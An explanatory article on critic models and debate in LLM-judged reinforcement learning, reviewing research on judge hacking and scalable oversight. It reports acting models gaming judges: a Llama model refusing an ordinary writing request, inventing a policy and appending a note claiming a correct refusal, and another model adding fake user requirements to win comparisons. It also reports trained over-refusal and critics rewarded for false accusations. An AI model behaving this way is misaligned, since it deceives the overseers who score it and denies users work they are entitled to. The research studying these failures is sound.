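# Critic Models in LLM-Judged Training and Their Effect on Reward Hacking

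## What goes wrong when an LLM judge alone assigns the reward?

A critic model is a language model that critiques another model's answer. A third model, the judge, reads the critique before scoring the answer. In the simpler setup without a critic, one model answers and another scores. Researchers add critics because the scores shape what the answering model learns, and if that model can raise its score by being persuasive, it will learn to do so.

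A large language model (LLM) is first trained to continue text, using a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the acting model, produces answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The algorithm has no measure of quality other than the reward, so giving a bad answer a high reward leads the model to produce more answers like it.

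In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares a final answer in mathematics with an answer key, or a set of tests for code. Many tasks have no such check, or only a partial one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives the example of a coding agent whose code should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. Human raters could assess maintainability, but a single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), which nobody can read at the pace of training. Developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, to read the prompt and the answer and assign the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect future training to use each generation of models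 to score the next.

### Reward rises, accuracy peaks and falls

Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. Where the errors are a judge's, and the model exploits them by persuading or misleading it, the term is judge hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the problem in one line:

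$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *J* the judge's score and *r*<sub>true</sub> the answer's actual quality. *B* stands for the judge's systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that include claims about their own quality, and *ε* is random noise. Training raises the sum through whichever term is easier to increase. Often that is *B*, because convincing a judge tends to be easier than solving the task, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out.

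When an LLM judge alone assigns the reward, that reward usually keeps rising, while answer accuracy, the share of answers that are correct by an independent check, rises for a while, peaks and then falls. This happened in Google DeepMind's judge-only run on mathematics problems. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, but its task was easy because its prompt included the true answer and it only had to score each solution from 1 to 5. Even so, the scores it gave rose sharply, test accuracy peaked early, and the acting model began printing surplus brackets and new HTML tags.

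A judge does not have to be very inaccurate for this to happen. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. A model can learn to exploit an error only if the error is predictable. In one experiment they cite, a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of questions were randomly flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly passed answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

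This also makes a judge's ordinary accuracy a poor guide to its safety. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained the same starting models against two related judges and found that the more accurate one was exploited more often. Exploitation appeared only on hard prompts, because GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. When nearly every honest attempt fails, one accepted trick scores far above that average.

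The danger grows when the judge is weaker than the model it scores, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) stress in the paper behind the DeepMind post of the same title. A judge that cannot solve a problem has to rely largely on how the solution looks, and a stronger model's mistakes look more convincing. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They add that nobody has yet directly measured during reinforcement learning how much such audits of fixed answers understate the problem.

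In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tracked the judge's errors through training. They trained models on medical and science questions against either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). The judge marked which criteria for a good answer each response met, and a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria marked as met. Among medical criteria newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one.

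On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop at step 200, because in every run the training judge's reward was highest at or next to the last checkpoint. Finding the peak normally requires true labels, and a developer who had them could use them as the reward instead of the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial solution, which compares the probability the acting model assigns to its own answers with and without the criteria in its prompt. In their four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method needs written criteria, though, and four runs are few. Most experiments on judge hacking avoid the problem by using mathematics, code or logic tasks and keeping the answer key out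 of training, so that it is used only for measurement.

### Counting the judge's errors

A judge that passes or fails answers can make a false acceptance, which passes a wrong answer, or a false rejection, which fails a correct one. Suppose a judge gives reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and we check 100 answers early in training and 100 later.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 55 |
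| True acceptances (TP) | 54 | 54 |
| False rejections (FN) | 6 | 1 |
| False acceptances (FP) | 12 | 41 |
| True rejections (TN) | 28 | 4 |
| Mean reward | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MCC | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The reward column looks like excellent progress, yet the model has become slightly worse at the task. The whole rise comes from wrong answers that now pass. The last row gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

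$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times C \times W \times R}}$$

Under the root, *A* is the number of answers the judge accepted, *C* the number that were correct, *W* the number that were wrong and *R* the number the judge rejected. The formula gives (54 × 28 − 12 × 6) / √(66 × 60 × 40 × 34), or 1440 / 2321, about 0.62, for the early answers. It gives (54 × 4 − 41 × 1) / √(95 × 55 × 45 × 5), or 175 / 1084, about 0.16, for the later ones. A value of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

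The same table shows that the acting model's reward comes to depend much less on whether its answer is correct. Early on, correct answers receive 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.30. Later, the averages are 0.98 and 0.91, a difference of only 0.07, so the reward does little to keep the model accurate.

Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four counts, detects hacking in either direction, and is less distorted than plain accuracy when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. Their working definition of reward hacking is a fall in MCC over training. MCC needs to be read alongside accuracy because it still depends somewhat on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the acting model in the example improved honestly to 90 correct answers out of 100, and the judge kept its early error rates of 30% and 10%, MCC would drop to 0.49 without any hacking.

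False rejections belong in the formula because they can teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" for half a point. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on those verdicts, then refused 98% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before training. It still had the knowledge, since it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when the words "I don't know" were blocked.

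In these experiments, when the grader accepted a false claim, the model memorised it for that question and carried almost nothing over to new ones. Style did carry over. When the grader favoured long answers, the model also wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This fits the usual pattern of judge hacking, since stray brackets and confident self-praise can fool a judge on any question.

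### Is a judge that reasons before scoring enough?

An obvious fix is a better judge, particularly one that reasons through an answer in writing before scoring it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, March 2026) tested this on general instructions with no answer key. The study used the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. This model scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these examples to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

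The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for scoring close to it. Three acting models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During these runs, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

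Training with non-reasoning judges produced a familiar pattern in which most acting models reached the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This happened at every judge size, though a larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak. Penalizing drift from the starting model did not prevent it at any of the four strengths tried, and neither did scoring criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt.

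With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, scores from gpt-oss-120b never fell. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. Training would have looked successful to anyone who saw only the plots.

When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful, the Llama model refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, added a note saying that the response had correctly refused, and invented a policy that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned that the request broke the rules and that the refusal was right, and gave it a 9. More than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected by hand used the same scheme. The judge's instructions already said to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and adding warnings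 about this specific pattern did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. In this study, GPT-4.1 judged the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing each model's answers with a baseline model's. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama model above, trained with a judge that scored one answer at a time, and a second Llama model, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that picked the better of two answers.

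| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge comparing pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge scoring single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 85.2 | 55.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter model matched o3, one of the strongest models in the comparison. The version trained on pairs did this by adding requirements to its answer and presenting them as the user's. Its own text met these requirements, while the rival's might not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine. The two Qwen acting models did not reach this level on the benchmark, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

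The imitation stage seems to be the main reason the gold standard's scores kept rising. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold standard's written reasoning, the ordinary hacking pattern returned. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold standard had hardly changed (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect). Acting models also hacked the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, even though its agreement was higher, at 87.8.

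Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that detailed supervision of the judge's reasoning matters. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that a judge trained to copy another judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so the same outputs fool both. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that models from different families share some of these weaknesses.

Longer reasoning by the judge raised the scores further. On average, gpt-oss-120b gave higher ratings to acting models trained with judges that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring than to those trained with judges that wrote 200 or 43. But the trick could also fool gpt-oss-120b, so its higher ratings don't show whether the longer reasoning led to better answers or to more effective deception.

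## How does a critique change the reward?

A critique changes what the judge reads before it votes. One of the mathematics problems Kenton and colleagues used shows why this can matter. At various times of the day, a boss puts letters 1 through 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

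A model trained with a judge alone answered 128. It reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would land on top before the secretary typed the pile from the top down. The judge repeated these steps with approval and passed the answer. But letter 9 can also arrive after the secretary has resumed typing, so if letters 2 and 5 are left, the order 5, 9, 2 is possible. The secretary may also have typed letter 9 before lunch. When *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704. If a critic had written only "5, 9, 2 is also possible", the judge could have checked that claim without solving the problem.

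### One training step

In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the acting model, the critic and the judge all work without the answer key. The acting model reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the question and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The judge reads the question, solution and critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct.

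The judge votes eight times independently. The acting model's reward, *r*, is the share of votes that pass the answer, and an opposing critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes pass the answer, the acting model gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and overlong critiques, the two rewards add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

Averaging several votes from the judge makes the reward steadier. When the judge is evenly split on an answer, a single vote gives either 0 or 1, while the average of eight votes has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. Averaging does not remove errors that all the votes share, such as a bias toward confident prose. The critique is meant to remove those errors.

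The acting model and the critic learn in the same run, which raises a practical problem. The training algorithm learns by comparing several versions of the same turn, but a debate has more than one turn, and each depends on those before it. Kenton and colleagues handle this as follows:

1. Pick one turn of the debate at random.
2. Generate the earlier turns once and hold them fixed.
3. Sample several versions of the chosen turn.
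4. Complete each version with a single sample of every later turn, and let the judge vote.
5. Update the model on the chosen turn only.

If the chosen turn is the answer, the algorithm compares several answers to the same question, each with its own critique. If it is the critique, the algorithm compares several critiques of the same answer, so the critic doesn't get credit just because the answer is bad. With one answer and one critique per debate, about half of each batch trains answering and half trains critiquing.

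After training, developers use only the acting model's first answer. Users get no critique, rebuttal or verdict, so the critic adds no computation to answering. This is also why Kenton and colleagues tolerate a critic that argues against correct solutions. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of the facts, and accept that it may lie, provided that the acting model's first answers become more accurate.

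### How lower rewards can teach the right answer

Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, the size of a reward matters less than the gap between the two. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, and training reinforces answers whose advantage is positive. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which rescales every advantage but leaves its sign alone.)

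Suppose the acting model writes four answers to one question, two right and two wrong. These invented scores show what might happen with and without a critic:

| Answer | Score, judge alone | Advantage | Score with critique | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.75 | +0.03 | 0.625 | +0.22 |
| B (right) | 0.625 | −0.09 | 0.625 | +0.22 |
| C (wrong, persuasive) | 1.0 | +0.28 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
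| D (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.125 | −0.28 |
| Average | 0.72 | | 0.41 | |

With the judge alone, training reinforces C most and makes B less likely, although B is right. With critiques, both right answers have positive advantages and both wrong ones have negative advantages, even though the total reward falls from 2.875 to 1.625, which would look like a setback on a plot of reward.

The critiques help here because they make C lose six votes and A only one. If each answer had lost exactly two votes, every advantage would have stayed the same and training would have continued to favour C. If a critic persuades the judge to reject everything, all four answers score 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the acting model learns nothing from the question.

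The critic is trained the same way, with a reward of one minus the answer's score. If one critique finds the flaw in answer C and leaves it with a score of 0.25, while another misses the flaw and leaves C at 1.0, the critic gets 0.75 for the first and 0 for the second, so it learns to find the flaw. Answer A is correct and would get six of the judge's eight votes without a critique. A mild remark removes one vote and gives the critic 0.375, while a confident false accusation removes four and gives it 0.75, so training reinforces the false accusation. Whether the critic mainly learns to find errors or to invent them depends on which moves more of the judge's votes.

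### The best answer against the worst critique

The ideal version of this game has a compact form:

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{c}\ J(a,c)$$

Here *a* is an answer, *c* is a critique of it, and *J*(*a*,*c*) is the judge's score after reading both. For each answer, the critic searches for the critique that gives the lowest score. The acting model then searches for the answer with the highest such score. An answer like C, which scores 1.0 without a critique, scores at most 0.25 under this objective.

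*RLAC* (2025), a method that trains an answering model against an adversarial critic, derives nearly the same formula from the idea of a checklist. A biography is fully correct only if every claim in it is true. Let *R*(*a*,*c*) be 1 if answer *a* passes check *c* and 0 if it fails. The answer is correct exactly when the minimum of *R* over all possible checks is 1. Running every check takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for a program with infinitely many possible inputs, so *RLAC* trains a critic to propose the check that the answer is most likely to fail. An external validator, such as a comparison with Wikipedia or a run of the code, then determines whether the answer passes that check.

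On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, this approach produced a factual precision of 0.889, compared with 0.867 for a method that checked every claim. It needed about 77,000 calls to the validator instead of 439,000. The critic's search can therefore replace much of the checking, at least when the checks are reliable.

Rhetoric doesn't affect a validator of this kind. If the critic calls a true claim false, the claim still passes and the critic earns nothing. An LLM judge doesn't offer this protection, so replacing *R* with *J* adds two assumptions. The first is that when an answer is wrong, the critic can find a real flaw and explain it. The second is that the judge can confirm a real flaw once the critic points it out and reject one the critic made up.

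Either assumption can fail. A critic with the same misconception as the acting model will overlook the error, and a judge may be unable to follow a correct objection to a difficult step. Kenton and colleagues describe another problem in their experiments, where the judge rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning. Because a faulty derivation can still end in the right number, a judge that has been shown a bad step may still have to work out the answer itself, which the critique was supposed to make unnecessary. The order 5, 9, 2 avoids this problem because it shows directly that the list behind the 128 is incomplete.

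Training also only approximates the minimum in the objective, because reaching it would require a perfect search. The critic writes one critique per sampled answer, and if that critique misses the flaw in a wrong answer, the answer keeps its high reward.

### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. In their version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues already proposed stopping after the opening answers once training was over.

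Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can assess both once the agents raise them. The approach depends on what they present as an empirical bet, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

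They support the bet with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm *H* that outputs yes or no. Training one agent to satisfy it can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)$$

which means that for question *q* there is some answer *x* that the judge accepts. Adding an opponent gives

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

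which means that there is an answer *x* that the judge accepts whatever the opponent's reply *y*. This is the max-min objective for a judge that says only yes or no. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and under perfect play longer debates let the same simple judge settle harder questions.

For example, suppose an agent states how many primes there are up to a million. It must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes its count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to one that is wrong. The agent then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, since no practical training method produces perfect play.

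The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images instead of language. Two players saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small image classifier. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to commit to one false digit at the start, which is a reason to make players commit to their answers before the debate begins. The players chose their moves by search and were not trained, so the experiment is evidence about the game and not about training.

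In the original version, Irving and colleagues let both agents choose what to argue for, including the same answer, so neither had to lie to win. In the version with one answer and one critic, the critic is rewarded with 1 − *r*, so it has to argue against the answer even when the acting model is right, and it then wins a vote only if the judge makes a mistake.

### Design choices

Kenton and colleagues tried prompting the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" that confirms sound solutions. But they kept the reward at 1 − *r*, so a critic that confirmed an answer and won all eight votes for it would earn nothing. In their runs, the critic followed the reward rather than the instruction.

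Changing the reward as well is difficult. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but objected that a developer has no independent definition of honesty to reward. The agents could then earn the reward by telling consistent lies. Kenton and colleagues likewise regard opposition as essential, because a debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. Some researchers instead reward the critic for the accuracy of the verdict, but this requires true labels during training.

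Developers must also decide whether to use one set of weights for both roles. Irving and colleagues favoured sharing weights because it keeps the players evenly matched, and a much stronger player might get away with lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Kenton and colleagues note that a separate critic of the same size would double the memory needed for weights. They shared weights but warn that learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

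*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) provides some evidence for sharing weights, since one model also plays both parts there and performs better than two separate models. Its critic does not write for a judge, though, so the result may not carry over. Sharing weights could also give the critic the same blind spots as the acting model, which would weaken the assumption that the critic can find that model's errors.

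Freezing the critic is simpler than training it and takes less compute. But the judge and a frozen critic form a fixed target, so the acting model can learn which errors the critic tends to miss. A trained critic can adapt as the answers change. *RLAC* found trained critics more effective than fixed ones, and in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than a judge alone. In *RLAC*, however, a validator checks the critic's criticisms, whereas a critic trained against an LLM judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors, just as the acting model can.

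Training both players can also produce cycles. Irving and colleagues describe a case in which both agents become honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer see any, so lying succeeds again. One countermeasure is to keep training against old opponents. In *Escaping the Verifier*, half of the critic's training prompts come from a store of the acting model's past outputs, so the critic still practises on tricks the acting model no longer uses.

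A debate can also have more turns, usually a rebuttal in which the acting model answers the critique before the judge votes. This gives the model a chance to expose a false accusation, and in Kenton and colleagues' version the rebuttal earns the same reward as the original answer. The judge still rules only on that original answer, so the model gains nothing by correcting itself in the rebuttal. But a rebuttal also gives the model another chance to persuade the judge, and a wrong answer can survive because the model defended it well. In the prime-counting game, extra turns help because each one narrows the dispute, whereas a rebuttal in ordinary language may only restate it.

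The number of turns also determines who speaks last. With a single critique, the critic speaks last and can tailor its attack to the finished answer, while the acting model has to prepare for every possible attack in advance. Kenton and colleagues consider this a clear advantage for the critic. The advantage is partly intended, since an answer must be convincing enough to withstand an attack the acting model hasn't seen. But if the advantage is too large, the judge rejects nearly every answer, right or wrong, so all the scores approach 0 and the reward no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

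Irving and colleagues suggested several remedies for an unfair order of play. The players could write their statements simultaneously, or hold two debates and reverse the order in the second. The judge could also give one side a head start, just as Go gives the second player extra points. Kenton and colleagues instead handicapped the critic by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

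### Critiques that serve other purposes

Two related methods also train models to write critiques, but without an opponent who tries to change a judge's mind. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the first, Critic-RM, to improve reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers. A language model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a provisional score, and Critic-RM keeps only the critiques whose scores agree with the human preference labels. Training starts with writing such critiques and gradually shifts to predicting the final score from the answer and the critique.

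Critic-RM predicted preferences 3.7% to 7.3% more accurately than standard reward models and LLM judges. It is closer to a judge that reasons before scoring than to a debate, because the same model writes the critique and gives the score, and it isn't rewarded for finding the strongest objection to an answer.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL, a method that uses critiques to repair answers. A model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the model revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 7.88% of first attempts were correct. One round of critique from the trained critic raised this to 11.76%, and three rounds raised it to 15.15%. When the model critiqued its own work without this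 training, it reached 8.36%.

In CTRL, tests determine the critic's reward, so sounding convincing doesn't increase it. The method works only where such tests exist. The model that writes the programs is frozen during training, so its first attempts don't improve and the critic is still needed afterward.

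## Do critiques make a judge's verdicts more accurate?

The simplest test of a critic involves no training. Researchers collect answers whose correctness they can check, show them to a judge with and without a critique, and compare the verdicts. This tests whether the judge can recognise a real flaw once a critic points it out. Because no model learns from the verdicts, the test doesn't show whether training would lead to answers or critiques that exploit the judge's weaknesses. A good result is therefore a minimum requirement for using a critic in training.

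### Critiques for human judges

The early experiments used people as judges. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. OpenAI, which ran the study, reported that labellers who saw eight critiques per summary found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than an unassisted group. The largest increase was in minor flaws. The assisted labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, and they gave the summaries lower ratings. These results don't show that the ratings became more accurate, because there is no correct rating of a summary to compare them with.

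McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and then rated critiques of those programs. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these ratings. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

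CriticGPT also invented bugs far more often than human reviewers did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms, so a developer has to balance missed bugs against false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's own.

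In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

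McAleese and colleagues did not train an acting model on the improved labels, which would have been expensive. They assumed that labels identifying more of the bugs would produce a better model, and warned that critics might introduce consistent biases.

### Debates for LLM judges

When the judge is a language model, the benefit of debate seems to depend on whether the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested judges on short stories that only the debaters could read. Judges were most accurate after a debate, less accurate after hearing a single model argue for one answer (consultancy), and least accurate with no help. Some of that benefit may come just from learning what is in the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found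 that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study that preceded the one on debate training, included questions in mathematics, science and logic where the judge had all the information the debaters had. The debaters' only advantage was that they were better at solving the problems. This setup is closer to the position of a judge in RLAIF, and the results were mixed.

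### A critic that is free to agree

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when a critic helps a weak judge. They used competitive programming problems with hidden tests from CodeContests+ and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another, and a solver must produce the exact output for a new grid.

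A strong model wrote each answer, and a second copy of it served as critic. Unlike the critic in debate training, this one was free to agree that the answer was right. It stated its position and gave reasons. A weaker model from the same company then decided whether the answer was correct, under four conditions:

- **Judge alone:** the judge saw only the problem and the answer.
- **Consultancy:** it also read the acting model's defence of the answer.
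- **One critique:** it read the answer and the critic's opening statement.
- **Full debate:** it also read rebuttals from both sides.

Elasky and colleagues measured the verdicts by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + FP + FN}\right)$$

The letters have the same meaning as in the MCC formula. In the earlier worked example, the judge's macro-F1 would fall from 0.81 to 0.44 as it accepted more and more wrong answers. Macro-F1 is useful here because most of the answers were right. If 61% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 61% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38 because it never rejects a wrong one.

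| Acting model and critic / judge | Task | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

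In the main comparison, full debate scored 15.7 points higher than consultancy with Opus and 14.0 points higher with both Gemini and the larger Qwen pairing. The difference was 1.4 points with gpt-oss and −0.2 with the smaller Qwen pairing, neither distinguishable from zero. The puzzle results come from about 120 tasks per pairing, so the gain with Opus could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. The code results come from nearly 1,000 tasks.

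The comparison between the "judge alone" and "one critique" columns is more relevant to a developer who now uses a judge alone. From the first column to the second, the same three pairings improve by 14.0, 17.7 and 18.5 points.

### Which errors the critique removes

Moving from consultancy to full debate cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 points on the three pairings that gained, as a share of all answers, while false rejections barely changed. Against the judge alone, the picture is less uniform:

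| Judge | False acceptances, alone | With one critique | False rejections, alone | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 19.2% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0% | 14.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3% | 11.1% | 13.8% | 11.4% |

The critique more than halved Qwen3.5-35B's false acceptances. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, nearly all the gain came from accepting correct answers it had been rejecting. Opus 4.5 solved only 29% of the puzzles by itself, and when it had only a grid to judge, it sometimes worked out a wrong rule and rejected a correct answer. Its critic often agreed with the answer and explained why. Opus 4.5's false acceptances rose by about four puzzles, which may be noise, but this pairing provides no evidence that a critique keeps a lone judge from accepting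 wrong answers.

One of the programming tasks shows how a critique can correct a judge's verdict. The problem gives a number of nodes *n* and a total *s*, and asks for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. The acting model's program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n*, so it tried to build trees that can't exist. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then passed the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it again, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total has to be at least 5, and failed the program.

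Working alone, the judge had tested only cases where the program was bound to look good.

Critics also made mistakes, mostly by approving wrong answers. They rejected correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle tasks and 3.0% to 10.7% of code tasks. In one code example, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that lowers a counter, and reported a failure that doesn't occur. When the acting model pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. A made-up trace looks convincing to a judge that can't run the code. Elasky and colleagues think such errors are rarer on puzzles because the judge can compare a made-up rule with several worked examples.

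### Better than the judge, not just better at checking

Not all five pairings benefited from a critic, even though every strong model was better at checking answers than at solving tasks. The models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. The old argument for critics, that checking an answer is easier than producing one, is therefore not enough to show that a critic will help.

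The gpt-oss pairing shows why the gap between solving and checking didn't predict the outcome. The 120B model solved 68% of the programming problems and, as critic, classified about 80% of the answers correctly. But the 20B judge already classified 83% correctly on its own, so the critic's opinion could add little. Such a gap also takes little skill to produce. A critic that approved every answer would be right exactly as often as the acting model, so any ability to spot mistakes makes checking more accurate than solving.

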